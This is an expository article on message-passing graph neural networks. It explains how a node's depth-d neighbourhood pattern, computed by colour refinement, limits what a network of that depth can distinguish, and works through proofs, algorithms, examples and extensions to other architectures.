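# Depth-limited neighbourhood patterns in message-passing graph networks

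## What a message-passing network computes

A graph neural network takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each of which joins two nodes. For example, a molecule can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Most graph neural networks are message-passing networks, which store a vector (a list of numbers) at every node. In each round, or layer, the network updates each node's vector using its current value and the vectors of neighbouring nodes. The number of layers is the network's depth, d.

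After d layers, a message-passing network's output at a node depends only on a certain record of the features around that node, called its depth-d pattern (d-pattern for short). Two nodes with the same d-pattern get the same output, whatever the weights. Conversely, a suitable network of the same depth can give different d-patterns different outputs, at least on graphs of limited size. Working out the patterns by hand can therefore partly settle whether an architecture suits a task before any training.

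### Graphs, features and multisets

The graph P – Q – R is a path of three nodes, with an edge between P and Q, an edge between Q and R, and none between P and R. Two nodes that share an edge are neighbours, and a node's degree is its number of neighbours, so Q has degree 2 and P and R have degree 1. Each node also has a node feature, the label or vector it carries before the first layer. In a molecule, this might be the chemical element. In this example, P and Q have the feature 1 and R has the feature 0. Much of the literature calls features colours when they come from a finite set, as these do.

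The neighbours of Q have no particular order, so their features form a multiset, a collection in which repeats count but order does not. For example, {1, 0} is the same multiset as {0, 1}, but {1, 1} is different from {1}.

Message passing applies the same rule at every node and takes the neighbours' vectors as a multiset, so it works on graphs of any size and its result does not depend on the order in which the nodes are listed. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (Schwarzentruber, 2026) gives two reasons not to feed the graph's adjacency matrix to an ordinary neural network instead. The matrix grows with the graph, so a network built for three nodes cannot take a thousand-node graph as input. Listing the same nodes in a different order also changes the matrix, so the network may give a different answer for the same graph.

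### One layer, in general and in numbers

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?*, write a layer as two steps. With $h_v^{(t)}$ for the vector at node $v$ after $t$ layers, and $N(v)$ for the set of neighbours of $v$, layer $t$ computes

$$m_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}^{(t)}\big(\{\!\{h_u^{(t-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\!\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}^{(t)}\big(h_v^{(t-1)},\, m_v^{(t)}\big).$$

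The starting vector $h_v^{(0)}$ is the node feature. AGGREGATE turns the neighbours' vectors into one vector and must ignore their order. The usual choices are the sum, the mean and the coordinate-by-coordinate maximum. COMBINE then merges the result with the node's own previous vector. Weights may differ between layers, but all nodes in a layer use the same ones.

Many familiar architectures are special cases of message passing. One variant of GraphSAGE puts each neighbour's vector through a small learned map, takes the maximum, and joins the result to the node's own vector. The graph convolutional network (GCN) treats the node as one of its own neighbours and averages all their vectors.

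For proofs a plainer layer is convenient. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020), in *On Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, work with

$$h_v^{(t)} = \sigma\Big(W_2^{(t)} h_v^{(t-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} W_1^{(t)} h_u^{(t-1)} + b^{(t)}\Big),$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, $b$ is a vector of constants (the bias) and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by 0 and leaves the others alone. The layer looks restrictive, a sum followed by a linear map, but it gives up less than one might think. Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, showed that even without the bias, networks of such layers can tell apart any nodes that the general form can, provided that different features start out as linearly independent vectors.

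Now the path P – Q – R, with features 1, 1 and 0. Every vector here is a single number. Let the first layer compute −3 times the node's own value plus 2 times the sum of its neighbours' values, then apply ReLU. (Schwarzentruber uses these weights on a small directed graph.)

| Node | Own value | Neighbours' values | Their sum | −3 × own + 2 × sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | {1} | 1 | −1 | 0 |
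| Q | 1 | {1, 0} | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| R | 0 | {1} | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The second and final layer has simpler weights and adds each node's own value to the sum of its neighbours' values. P gets 0 + 0 = 0, Q gets 0 + (0 + 2) = 2, and R gets 2 + 0 = 2.

The first layer gave P and Q the same value, although P has one neighbour and Q has two. This happened because R has feature 0, which adds nothing to the sum at Q. A one-hot encoding fixes this by representing feature 1 as the vector (1, 0) and feature 0 as (0, 1). The sums at P and Q then become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which suitable weights can keep distinct. So one network may give two nodes the same value while another network of the same depth gives them different values.

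### Outputs for nodes and for graphs

The last layer leaves one vector at each node. In a node-level task, the network uses each node's final vector alone to compute an answer for that node, such as whether the service should recommend a person. A simple way to get a yes-or-no answer is to compare the final value with a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the path's final values 0, 2, 2 give "no" for P and "yes" for Q and R.

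A graph-level task has one answer for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic, so the network needs a readout, a function that combines all the final node vectors into one output. Like aggregation, the readout must not depend on the order of the nodes. Sum, mean and maximum are again the common choices, often followed by an ordinary neural network. A sum readout on the path gives 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. Some designs also read out earlier layers. The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) of Xu and colleagues applies a readout after every layer and concatenates the results, because features from early layers sometimes generalise better than those from late ones.

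The readout is the only step described so far that combines information from distant nodes. It comes last, and its output goes to the user, not back to the nodes.

### One hop per layer

Before the first layer, the vector at a node $v$ depends only on the feature of $v$. The first layer mixes in the features of the neighbours. The second layer mixes in the neighbours' vectors, which now depend on the features of their own neighbours, so the vector at $v$ comes to depend on nodes two edges away. Each further layer extends the range by one edge, or hop. After $d$ layers, the vector at $v$ can depend only on nodes at distance $d$ or less.

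On the path, a change to the feature of R takes two layers to reach P, which is two hops away. If the feature of R changes from 0 to 1 and we run the two layers again, P still has the value 0 after the first layer, because its only neighbour is Q and the feature of Q has not changed. But Q now has the value −3 + 2 × 2 = 1 instead of 0. In the second layer, P adds this 1 to its own 0 and ends with 1 instead of 0.

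Training cannot help when a task needs information from farther away than the network's depth allows. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) calls this failure underreaching. For some tasks, no fixed depth is enough. Yehudai and colleagues give the example of a graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two of its nodes, which a network can compute only if its depth grows with the graph.

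Schwarzentruber describes networks with global readout, in which every layer also adds up the vectors of all nodes and feeds the total back to each node. A feature can then influence the whole graph after one layer, so the hop-by-hop argument fails and the d-pattern no longer determines the output.

In a d-layer network, information can reach a node from up to distance d, but the node's final vector generally does not determine its d-hop neighbourhood, which consists of all nodes within distance d and all edges among them. Papers often describe the network as capturing this neighbourhood, but it generally does not, because the vectors that neighbours pass along do not identify their senders. If two routes lead from the same distant node to $v$, that node's feature arrives twice, and nothing distinguishes this from two separate nodes with equal features each reaching $v$ once.

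Morris and colleagues give the example of a graph made of a triangle and a separate cycle of four nodes, with the same feature on all seven nodes. Each node has exactly two neighbours, so in the first layer every node combines the same vector with the same multiset of two copies of it, and all seven get the same result. The same happens in every later layer, so the seven vectors stay equal. The two neighbours of a triangle node are adjacent to each other, while those of a node on the 4-cycle are not. The network cannot detect this difference at any depth, even though the whole triangle lies within one hop of each of its nodes.

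### The two claims

The d-pattern says exactly how much does get through. The 0-pattern of a node is its feature, and its d-pattern is its own (d−1)-pattern together with the multiset of its neighbours' (d−1)-patterns. Two claims about it carry most of the subject:

1. Two nodes with the same d-pattern get the same output from every message-passing network with d layers.
2. For graphs of bounded size with features from a finite set, some network with d layers gives different outputs to any two nodes whose d-patterns differ.

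The first claim holds for every network, so more data, a wider network or a better optimiser will not remove a failure that follows from it. The second claim is only that some network has good weights, and training may not find them. In the worked example above, an ordinary network merged P and Q after one layer even though their 1-patterns differ.

The size bound in the second claim also matters. Morris and colleagues proved their version one graph at a time, so the weights may depend on the graph. Schwarzentruber states it for one network that works for all graphs with at most n nodes, though a larger n may need a different network. Yehudai and colleagues show that once a network has given each pattern its own code, two extra layers are enough to turn the codes into any chosen outputs between −1 and 1.

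The first claim holds for more architectures than the second, but only under conditions that are worth checking before applying it to a real network. According to *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, all nodes must share the same functions; the layers must have no separate access to the graph's table of edges or to statistics of the whole graph; the initial features must contain no node identifiers; and the readout must depend only on the multiset of final vectors. Designers sometimes break a condition on purpose. For example, the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes networks that add random or positional features to the nodes to separate those that would otherwise look alike.

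### History

The pattern is older than graph networks. In *The Reduction of a Graph to Canonical Form* (1968), Weisfeiler and Leman sorted the nodes of a graph into classes by their number of neighbours, then sorted them again by how many neighbours each node has in each class, repeating this until no class split. They noted that chemists already had similar methods, and their own algorithm also classified pairs of nodes. Ponomarenko, in *The original paper by Weisfeiler and Leman*, recounts that an expert in chemical databases had given them the problem, and that their conjectures, which amounted to saying that the algorithm decides whether two graphs are the same, turned out to be false. The sorting of single nodes is now called colour refinement, or the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test (1-WL), and its classes after d rounds are the d-patterns. Scarselli, Gori and colleagues (2009),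 in *Computational capabilities of graph neural networks*, studied the original graph neural network using unfolding trees, which record all possible walks outwards from a node. They showed that the network can approximate the functions that give equal values to nodes with equal trees. In 2018 Morris and colleagues and Xu and colleagues independently proved that message-passing networks distinguish at most what colour refinement distinguishes, and that suitable ones match it. D'Inverno, Bianchini and colleagues (2021), in *A New Perspective on the Approximation Capability of GNNs*, proved that unfolding trees and colour refinement sort nodes into the same classes. The name "d-pattern" comes from Yehudai and colleagues, who used it to explain why networks that solve a task perfectly on small graphs can fail on large ones.

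## Computing a node's depth-d pattern

A node's d-pattern has three equivalent forms. It is defined as a nested record. It can also be represented as a tree of walks, which is the easiest form to draw and reason about, or as a single number. In practice people compute the number, using d rounds of colour refinement.

### The recursive definition

In symbols, with $x_v$ for the feature of node $v$, the definition is

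$$p_0(v) = x_v, \qquad p_d(v) = \big(p_{d-1}(v),\ \{\!\{p_{d-1}(u) : u \in N(v)\}\!\}\big).$$

*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2021) describes the first few patterns when all nodes start with the same feature. The 1-pattern is the node's degree. The 2-pattern is its degree together with the degrees of its neighbours. The 3-pattern adds the number of neighbours with each possible 2-pattern.

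The full record soon becomes unwieldy, because each level contains complete copies of the level below.

### The unfolding tree

The depth-0 tree $T_0(v)$ is a single vertex with the feature of $v$. The tree $T_d(v)$ has a root with the feature of $v$ and, below it, one copy of $T_{d-1}(u)$ for each neighbour $u$ of $v$. Two trees count as equal if reordering children turns one into the other.

Each path from the root to the bottom follows a walk of d steps in the graph, and each such walk appears exactly once. Ito, Koutra and Wiens (2025), in *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning*, use this correspondence to compare message passing with networks that read random walks. A walk may revisit nodes, including the one it just left, so if $u$ is a child of $v$ in the tree and has a level below it, a copy of $v$ appears among the children of $u$.

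The tree contains more information than a list of the features met on each walk. For example, in graphs without features, a node whose two neighbours have degrees 1 and 3 and a node whose two neighbours both have degree 2 each have four two-step walks. Their lists are therefore the same, but their trees differ.

### Why the three forms agree

Colour refinement first gives each node a number that stands for its feature. In each round, it gives every node a new number that stands for the pair of its current number and the multiset of its neighbours' current numbers. Different pairs get different numbers.

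For any depth $d$, two nodes, in the same graph or in different graphs, have the same $d$-pattern if and only if they have the same depth-$d$ tree, and if and only if they have the same colour after $d$ rounds. The proof is by induction on $d$, the method D'Inverno and colleagues used for trees and colours.

At depth 0, each form is just the feature. Now suppose that the three forms agree at depth d−1.

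*Patterns and colours.* A node's colour after d rounds represents a pair built like its d-pattern, but with colours from round d−1 in place of (d−1)-patterns. By assumption, two nodes share a colour after d−1 rounds exactly when they share a (d−1)-pattern. So their pairs of colours match exactly when their d-patterns match.

*From patterns to trees.* Suppose $u$ and $v$ have the same d-pattern. Then they also have the same (d−1)-pattern and the same features. Their neighbours can be paired so that the two nodes in each pair have the same (d−1)-pattern and therefore, by assumption, the same depth-(d−1) tree. So $T_d(u)$ and $T_d(v)$ have the same feature at the root and the same collection of subtrees below it.

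*From trees to patterns.* Suppose $T_d(u) = T_d(v)$. The children of the two roots then match, and we can pair the neighbours of $u$ with those of $v$ so that the nodes in each pair have equal depth-(d−1) trees and hence, by the inductive assumption, equal (d−1)-patterns. Removing the bottom level of both trees gives $T_{d-1}(u) = T_{d-1}(v)$, so $u$ and $v$ also have equal (d−1)-patterns by the same assumption. Their d-patterns are therefore equal.

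The last step also shows that the definition is partly redundant, because a node's own feature and its neighbours' (d−1)-patterns already determine its own (d−1)-pattern. Keeping the old pattern in the record does no harm, and it makes clear that a round can split a group of nodes that share a colour but can never merge two groups.

### The algorithm

1. Collect all the graphs whose nodes are to be compared. Create one empty dictionary and one counter for all of them.
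2. Give each node a starting colour, with equal numbers for equal features. If there are no features, every node gets 0. Set the counter to the first unused number.
3. For each node, build a key from its own colour and the sorted list of its neighbours' colours. Sorting removes any dependence on the order in which the computer stores the neighbours.
4. Look the key up in the dictionary. If it is missing, store it with the next number from the counter. The stored number is the node's new colour.
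5. When all nodes have their new colours, replace the old ones all at once. This ends the round.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 d times to get the d-patterns. To get the final colouring instead, repeat them until a round leaves the number of distinct colours unchanged.

Step 5 matters because updating colours in place would mix colours from two different rounds in one key. The counter never restarts, so a number cannot have different meanings in different rounds.

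### A triangle with a tail

Let nodes a, b and c form a triangle, with a path c – d – e – f attached at c. (Node d is unrelated to the depth d.) No node has a feature, so all six start with colour 0. Each cell below gives a node's key and then its new colour. In the key, the node's own colour comes before the semicolon.

| Node | Neighbours | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | (0; 0, 0) → 1 | (1; 1, 2) → 4 | (4; 4, 5) → 8 |
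| b | a, c | (0; 0, 0) → 1 | (1; 1, 2) → 4 | (4; 4, 5) → 8 |
| c | a, b, d | (0; 0, 0, 0) → 2 | (2; 1, 1, 1) → 5 | (5; 4, 4, 4) → 9 |
| d | c, e | (0; 0, 0) → 1 | (1; 1, 2) → 4 | (4; 5, 6) → 10 |
| e | d, f | (0; 0, 0) → 1 | (1; 1, 3) → 6 | (6; 4, 7) → 11 |
| f | e | (0; 0) → 3 | (3; 1) → 7 | (7; 6) → 12 |
| Distinct colours | | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The graph starts with one colour and has three, four and five colours after the first, second and third rounds. A fourth round again gives five, so the process stops. Nodes a and b have the same colour in every round because swapping them leaves the graph unchanged.

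Nodes a and d both have degree 2, with one neighbour of degree 2 and one of degree 3, so they have the same 2-pattern. No two-layer message-passing network can therefore distinguish them, even though a lies in a triangle and d does not.

Round 3 separates a and d. Both are neighbours of c, so the difference comes from their other neighbours. The other neighbour of a is b, which is next to c, a node of degree 3. The other neighbour of d is e, which is next to f, the end of the tail. As a result, the depth-3 tree of a has 11 vertices on its bottom level and the tree of d has 9. The third round separates the two nodes because the degrees of nodes two steps away happen to differ here, not because it detects the triangle itself.

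### How many rounds a graph can need

If a round splits no group, the next round starts from the same grouping and splits nothing either, so the grouping is final. This final grouping is called the stable colouring. Two nodes with the same stable colour have the same pattern at every depth.

A graph with n nodes starts with at least one colour and can end with at most n. Each round before the stable colouring adds at least one colour, so n−1 rounds always suffice. On a path without features, the difference between the two ends and the other nodes moves inwards one step per round, so the colouring stabilises after (n−1)/2 rounds, rounded down. Most graphs need far fewer. If each possible edge is present independently with probability 1/2, two rounds are almost always enough for a large graph.

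For a long time nobody knew whether any graph with more than one node needed all n−1 rounds. Kiefer and McKay (2020), in *The Iteration Number of Colour Refinement*, proved that infinitely many do. Such a graph must gain exactly one colour in every round, so it has exactly two different degrees and ends with every node a different colour. The smallest examples have 10 nodes, and there are 16 of them. Kiefer and McKay found examples for most sizes from 10 upwards, but not for 24, the first gap. They also showed that for every n ≥ 10 some graph needs at least n−2 rounds. Kiefer and de Mel (2025), in *A Classification of Long-Refinement Graphs for Colour Refinement*, classified all graphs with degrees up to 4 that need n−1 rounds. Their classification explains the gaps, because it shows that no graph of a missing size with degrees 2 and 3 needs n−1 rounds.

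The diameter does not bound the number of rounds, although D'Inverno and colleagues state that it does. For example, a path of nine nodes plus a hub joined to all of them has diameter two. Round 1 separates the hub and the two ends of the path from the rest, and each later round separates the next pair of nodes inward, so the middle node gets its own colour only in round 4. They assume in their proof that a tree contains nothing new once it has reached every node. But the tree's vertices carry features, not identities, so longer walks can still reveal how the nodes are arranged.

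Comparing nodes of two different graphs can take even more rounds. In *Universal covers, color refinement, and two-variable counting logic*, Krebs and Verbitsky (2014) built pairs of n-node graphs that each reach a stable colouring in fewer than n rounds but need nearly 2n when coloured together. A program that stops as soon as each graph is stable on its own may therefore report two nodes as equal when their patterns differ at a greater depth, so the test in step 6 has to count colours over all the graphs at once. Comparing whole graphs by how many nodes have each colour takes fewer rounds. Kiefer and de Mel prove that, for n ≥ 3, if these counts ever differ between two graphs with at most n nodes, they differ after fewer than n−1 rounds.

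The colouring after d rounds is the right one for judging a particular network with d layers. The stable colouring shows whether a message-passing network of any depth could separate two nodes.

### Running time

Let the graph have n nodes and m edges. In one round, the program reads each node's colour once for its own key and each edge twice, once from each end, so the keys contain n + 2m numbers in total. In the triangle with a tail, that is 6 + 12 = 18. Sorting need not add much time, because if the program goes through the nodes in order of colour and appends each node's colour to its neighbours' lists, every list comes out sorted. So d rounds take time proportional to d(n + m).

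Computing the stable colouring this way can take up to n−1 rounds, so the time can grow like nm, as it does on long paths. Berkholz, Bonsma and Grohe (2015), in *Tight Lower and Upper Bounds for the Complexity of Canonical Colour Refinement*, give a method that takes time of order (n + m) log n. It compares nodes against one colour group at a time. When a group splits, the method can skip the largest part, because a node's neighbour count there is its count for the old group minus its counts for the other parts. The method therefore revisits a node's edges only when the node's group has shrunk to at most half its former size, which can happen at most log₂ n times. Berkholz and colleagues also prove that no method based on splitting groups in this way can do better on every graph.

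For a fixed depth d, plain rounds are the right choice. The fast method uses new groups as soon as they appear, so its intermediate groupings do not correspond to rounds, and stopping it early does not give the d-patterns. With d = 2 or 3, plain rounds take little time anyway.

### Exact dictionary, hashing and batches

An exact dictionary introduces no errors, but every part of the computation needs access to it, which is awkward when many machines share the work. The usual alternative is to compute a hash, a fixed-length number derived from the key, and use it as the new colour. Graphs can then be processed separately and the colours still match.

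Hashing carries a small chance of a collision, in which two different keys get the same hash. With k different keys and hashes of b bits, a good hash function produces about $k^2/2^{b+1}$ collisions on average. For a million keys, that is over 100 collisions with 32 bits, but only about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ with 64 bits. Collisions can make different patterns look the same, but they cannot make equal patterns look different, so a reported difference is always real. Rerunning with another hash function or an exact dictionary can confirm a reported match.

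*Scaling Weisfeiler-Leman Expressiveness Analysis to Massive Graphs with GPUs* (Biondi, Tribastone and Tschaikowski, 2026) replaces the keys with sums, in a method that suits graphics processors. Each pass assigns every colour a random 64-bit integer, adds up the integers of each node's neighbours, and separates nodes of the same colour if their sums differ. The probability of a wrong result is at most one in a billion, provided that neither the number of nodes nor any degree exceeds 2³². In the worst case the method is slower than that of Berkholz and colleagues, but it ran up to 138 times faster than standard programs on ordinary processors. An older method that used similar sums of decimal fractions merged colours on several of the test graphs without any warning, because of rounding errors.

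Biondi and colleagues also handle graphs too large for the processor's memory, including some with over 30 billion edges. They divide the edges into batches and let two nodes share a colour only if each has all its outgoing edges in the same batch. The other nodes temporarily get colours of their own. The result is a valid stable colouring, but it may have more colours than necessary. The excess was within 5% on graphs small enough to check. Nodes with the same colour are still guaranteed to have the same pattern, but nodes with different colours may also have the same pattern. A hash collision causes the opposite error by giving the same colour to nodes with different patterns.

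For a fixed depth, a simpler method splits the work exactly. The d-pattern of $v$ depends only on nodes within d steps of $v$, so a program can extract that part of the graph, run d rounds on it with the shared dictionary, and keep only the colour of $v$. The colours of the other nodes may be wrong because parts of their neighbourhoods may be missing.

### Common errors

Colours from different graphs can't be reliably compared if each graph has its own dictionary. Suppose one run colours a triangle and another colours the complete graph on four nodes. In round 1, the triangle's key (0; 0, 0) and the other graph's key (0; 0, 0, 0) are each the first entry in their own dictionary, so both become colour 1. The nodes then appear to match, although their degrees are 2 and 3. Berkholz and colleagues number their colours so that two copies of the same graph always get the same colours, but this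 doesn't solve the problem for different graphs. Sharing one dictionary across runs avoids it, as does colouring all the graphs together as if they were one graph.

A node's 0-pattern is its input feature, so a network with d message-passing layers corresponds to d rounds of colour refinement and to a tree with d + 1 levels. Some descriptions of colour refinement start from the degrees, which on a graph without features are already the result of round 1. Two more rounds then give the 3-pattern, which in the example above would wrongly suggest that a two-layer network can separate a and d. Starting from the degrees is correct if the network receives them as input features. The last round, which only confirms that the colouring is stable, does not count towards the depth, and neither do layers that act on each node separately.

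A program that compares d-hop neighbourhoods instead of d-patterns can separate nodes whose d-patterns are equal. In the example, node a and node d have equal 2-patterns, but the 2-hop neighbourhood of node a contains only a, b, c and d, while that of node d is the whole graph. Equal d-hop neighbourhoods, however, always give equal d-patterns.

Some authors use trees in which a walk may not turn straight back. Krebs and Verbitsky show that, on connected graphs without features, such trees cut off at a given depth group nodes exactly as the full trees do. The recursive definition no longer applies, though, because the subtree below a child $u$ of $v$ lacks the branch back to $v$ and is therefore not the tree of $u$. A program that builds these trees has to keep a separate subtree for each pair of node and parent. Leaving out every node already visited, as a breadth-first search does, is wrong.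 In the example, the search from a finds one new node at distance 2 and the search from d finds three, so a and d would wrongly seem to differ at depth 2.

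## Proving that the output depends only on the pattern

Colour refinement involves no weights, yet its result limits what any message-passing network can output. Morris and colleagues proved this for colours, and Yehudai and colleagues restated it for d-patterns. If two nodes have the same d-pattern, every message-passing network with d layers computes the same vector at both:

$$p_d(v) = p_d(w) \;\Longrightarrow\; h_v^{(d)} = h_w^{(d)}.$$

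"Every" covers all widths, all weights, trained or not, and all choices of AGGREGATE and COMBINE. Morris and colleagues compare nodes of one graph. Comparing nodes of two graphs needs no separate proof, because the two can be treated as a single graph with no edges between its parts, so no message passes from one part to the other.

### The proof

The proof needs four assumptions about the network.

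1. *Initial vectors.* Nodes with the same feature start with the same vector.
2. *Neighbours only.* A layer computes a node's new vector from the node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors, and from nothing else.
3. *Order-independence.* Reordering the neighbours does not change the result of AGGREGATE.
4. *Shared functions.* Within a layer, all nodes use the same AGGREGATE and the same COMBINE.

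The induction shows that, for every t from 0 to d, two nodes with the same t-pattern have the same vector after t layers.

For t = 0 the pattern is the feature, and equal features give equal initial vectors (assumption 1).

Let t be at least 1, suppose the claim holds for t−1, and let v and w have the same t-pattern. By the definition of the pattern, v and w have the same (t−1)-pattern, so their own vectors after t−1 layers are equal. Their neighbours also have the same multiset of (t−1)-patterns, so we can pair the neighbours of v one-to-one with neighbours of w that have the same (t−1)-pattern. Paired neighbours have equal vectors after t−1 layers by the induction hypothesis, so v and w have equal multisets of neighbour vectors. AGGREGATE and COMBINE are each the same function at both nodes (assumption 4). AGGREGATE ignores order (assumption 3), so it returns the same result at v and w.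 COMBINE takes only this result and the node's own vector as input (assumption 2), so v and w have the same vector after t layers.

In the triangle with a tail, for example, node a has neighbours b and c, and node d has neighbours e and c. We can pair b with e and c with itself. Nodes b and e have the same vector after the first layer, so the second layer combines the same values at a and at d.

The proof requires only that a function gives equal outputs for equal inputs, so it holds for any weights. Different layers may use different functions, since assumption 4 concerns only the nodes within one layer. Different features may start with the same vector, since this can only make outputs more alike. The converse also requires functions that map different inputs to different outputs.

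Node identifiers or random features violate the first assumption. A layer that checks whether two neighbours share an edge violates the second, and a recurrent network that reads the neighbours in the order the file lists them violates the third. A separate weight matrix for each node violates the fourth.

This makes it easy to check an implementation by running the untrained network on two nodes with equal d-patterns. If the outputs clearly differ, the code uses information that the pattern leaves out. Differences in the last few digits are harmless, because adding rounded numbers in a different order can change the sum slightly.

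### Restating the theorem for other layers

When a layer has other inputs, the induction still works if the pattern records those inputs. We can define such a pattern by listing everything the update at a node uses and replacing the previous vectors with the previous patterns.

| Change to the layer | What determines the output after d layers |
|---|---|
| Messages use edge features | The d-pattern, with each neighbour's (d−1)-pattern stored together with the feature of the connecting edge |
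| Messages follow directed edges | The d-pattern, with only the nodes that send to v counted as its neighbours |
| Separate aggregation along and against the edges | A pattern with two multisets, one for each direction |
| Messages depend on both endpoints | The ordinary d-pattern |
| Attention over neighbours | The ordinary d-pattern |
| Polynomial filters of degree k | The kd-pattern |
| Messages scaled by the sender's degree | The d-pattern, with each node's degree added to its feature |
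| Global readout in every layer | The d-pattern and the histogram of (d−1)-patterns in the whole graph |

Edge features can distinguish nodes that would otherwise have the same pattern. In acetic acid, drawn without its hydrogen atoms, one carbon atom has two oxygen neighbours, one joined by a double bond and the other by a single bond. The two oxygens have the same pattern at every depth if bond types are ignored, but differ after one round if they are included. Geerts, Mazowiecki and Pérez (2020), in *Let's Agree to Degree*, prove their theorems without edge labels but note that most of them carry over if colour refinement includes the labels.

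An undirected edge can become directed by accident. Some software expects two entries for each undirected edge, one per direction. If the data has only one, messages flow one way. On a path A → B → C, node A then receives no messages, so its vector depends only on its own feature at any depth.

An attention layer computes a weighted sum over a node's neighbours. It scores each neighbour using the node's vector and that neighbour's vector, then divides by the total score over the neighbourhood to get the weight. The weights depend only on the node's own vector and the multiset of its neighbours' vectors, so the original proof covers the whole layer. *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization* (2020) lists graph attention networks among the standard message-passing networks.

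A single filter layer can count as several rounds of message passing. It multiplies the node vectors by a function of a matrix that describes the graph, such as the adjacency matrix. Multiplying by the adjacency matrix once replaces each node's vector with the sum of its neighbours' vectors, which is one round. In *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs*, Vasileiou, Cervino and colleagues (2026) use this to show that a polynomial filter of degree k amounts to k rounds. They also prove that networks with general linear filters, which apply any function to the matrix's eigenvalues, distinguish the same graphs as message-passing networks do. On given graphs, such a filter equals some polynomial filter, but the degree can grow with the graph, so the bound comes from the stable colouring rather than from any fixed depth.

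### Global readout and virtual nodes

A global readout in every layer breaks assumption 2, because each node also receives an aggregate of all node vectors. *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization* describes such a readout as an easy way to pass information between separate components of a graph, which ordinary message passing cannot do.

Let $H_t$ be the histogram of t-patterns, which counts the nodes with each t-pattern in the graph. The vector at v after d layers now depends only on the d-pattern of v and on $H_{d-1}$. The proof adds one step to the induction. After t−1 layers, a node's vector depends only on its (t−1)-pattern and, when $t \ge 2$, on $H_{t-2}$. Each (t−1)-pattern contains a (t−2)-pattern, so $H_{t-1}$ determines $H_{t-2}$. Two graphs with the same $H_{t-1}$ therefore have the same multiset of node vectors after t−1 layers, so the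 readout in layer t is the same for both.

All nodes of a graph share the same histogram, so a global readout cannot separate two nodes of the same graph that have the same d-pattern. It helps only with nodes in different graphs. In the earlier example of a triangle and a 4-cycle with equal features, a readout that sums ones gives 3 at each triangle node and 4 at each 4-cycle node if the two are separate graphs, so one layer tells them apart. If they are two components of one graph, all seven nodes receive 7 and stay identical. For node classification on a single large graph, adding a readout therefore does not separate any nodes that an ordinary network of the same depth could not.

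With a sum readout, the whole histogram can influence the output. With a mean, only the proportions of the patterns can, so the triangle and the 4-cycle again get the same output. With a maximum, only the set of patterns present can. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (2025) makes a similar distinction between counting and non-counting readouts. Either kind can detect that some node has a given property, but only a counting readout can detect that exactly three nodes have it. The histogram version of the theorem also covers graph transformers, in which every node attends to every other, as long as they have no extra features that encode position.

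A virtual node has much the same effect through message passing. *Graph convolutions that can finally model local structure* (2020) describes it as an extra node with its own weights and an edge to every other node. The separate weights do not violate assumption 4, because one shared rule can include a test for a feature that marks the virtual node. The timing can differ, though. If the virtual node updates at the same time as the others, information takes one layer to reach it and another to return, so the output after d layers depends on $H_{d-2}$. If it instead updates within each layer, after the ordinary nodes, $H_d$ can influence the output.

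Batch normalisation can act as a hidden readout. During training it rescales each node's vector using the mean and variance over all nodes in the batch, so a node's output can depend on the other graphs in the batch. After training, the usual implementation uses stored constants instead, so the ordinary theorem applies again.

These results concern which nodes a network can separate. A different question, still partly open, is which yes-or-no properties a single network with readout can decide on graphs of all sizes. According to *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (2026), such networks can express every property definable in a logic whose formulas use two variables and can require "at least k nodes", as well as at least one property that is definable in first-order logic but not in this one. Cuenca Grau, Feng and Walega found an exact logical description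 for the case in which both aggregation and readout are bounded, meaning that they count repeats only up to a fixed number.

### The graph convolution is one step ahead

The original graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling does not simply average. It divides each message by the square root of both endpoints' degrees, after adding one to each degree because every node also counts as its own neighbour:

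$$h_v^{(t)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{W^{(t)} h_u^{(t-1)}}{\sqrt{(1+\deg v)(1+\deg u)}}\Big).$$

The degree of the sender u is part of u's 1-pattern. In an ordinary network, it could reach v only in the second layer, but here it reaches v in the first.

To see the effect, give every node the feature 1, let the weight be 1 and use ReLU. On a path of three nodes, the centre has degree 2 and each end has degree 1. On a cycle, every node has degree 2. One layer gives:

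| Node | Own term | Neighbours' terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the path | 1/3 | 2 × 1/√6 | 1.15 |
| Any node of a cycle | 1/3 | 2 × 1/3 | 1.00 |

The centre of the path and the cycle node have the same 1-pattern, a node with feature 1 whose two neighbours also have feature 1. An ordinary one-layer network must give them the same output, but the GCN gives them different outputs. Their 2-patterns differ because the neighbours have degree 1 in the path and degree 2 in the cycle.

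The same thing happens one layer later in the triangle with a tail. Nodes a and d have equal 2-patterns, and after one GCN layer with the settings above, both have value 0.955. After the second layer, a has 0.959 and d has 0.999. So a two-layer GCN can separate two nodes that no ordinary two-layer network can separate.

The theorem still holds if we treat the degree as part of the node feature. The GCN then satisfies all four assumptions, so its output after d layers depends only on the d-pattern built from features and degrees. Geerts and colleagues proved a corresponding result for every network whose messages may depend on the endpoints' degrees. They showed that d layers of such a network cannot distinguish nodes that have the same colour after d+1 rounds of colour refinement. In their proof, an ordinary network uses an extra first layer to count each node's neighbours, then reproduces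 the degree-dependent network one layer behind.

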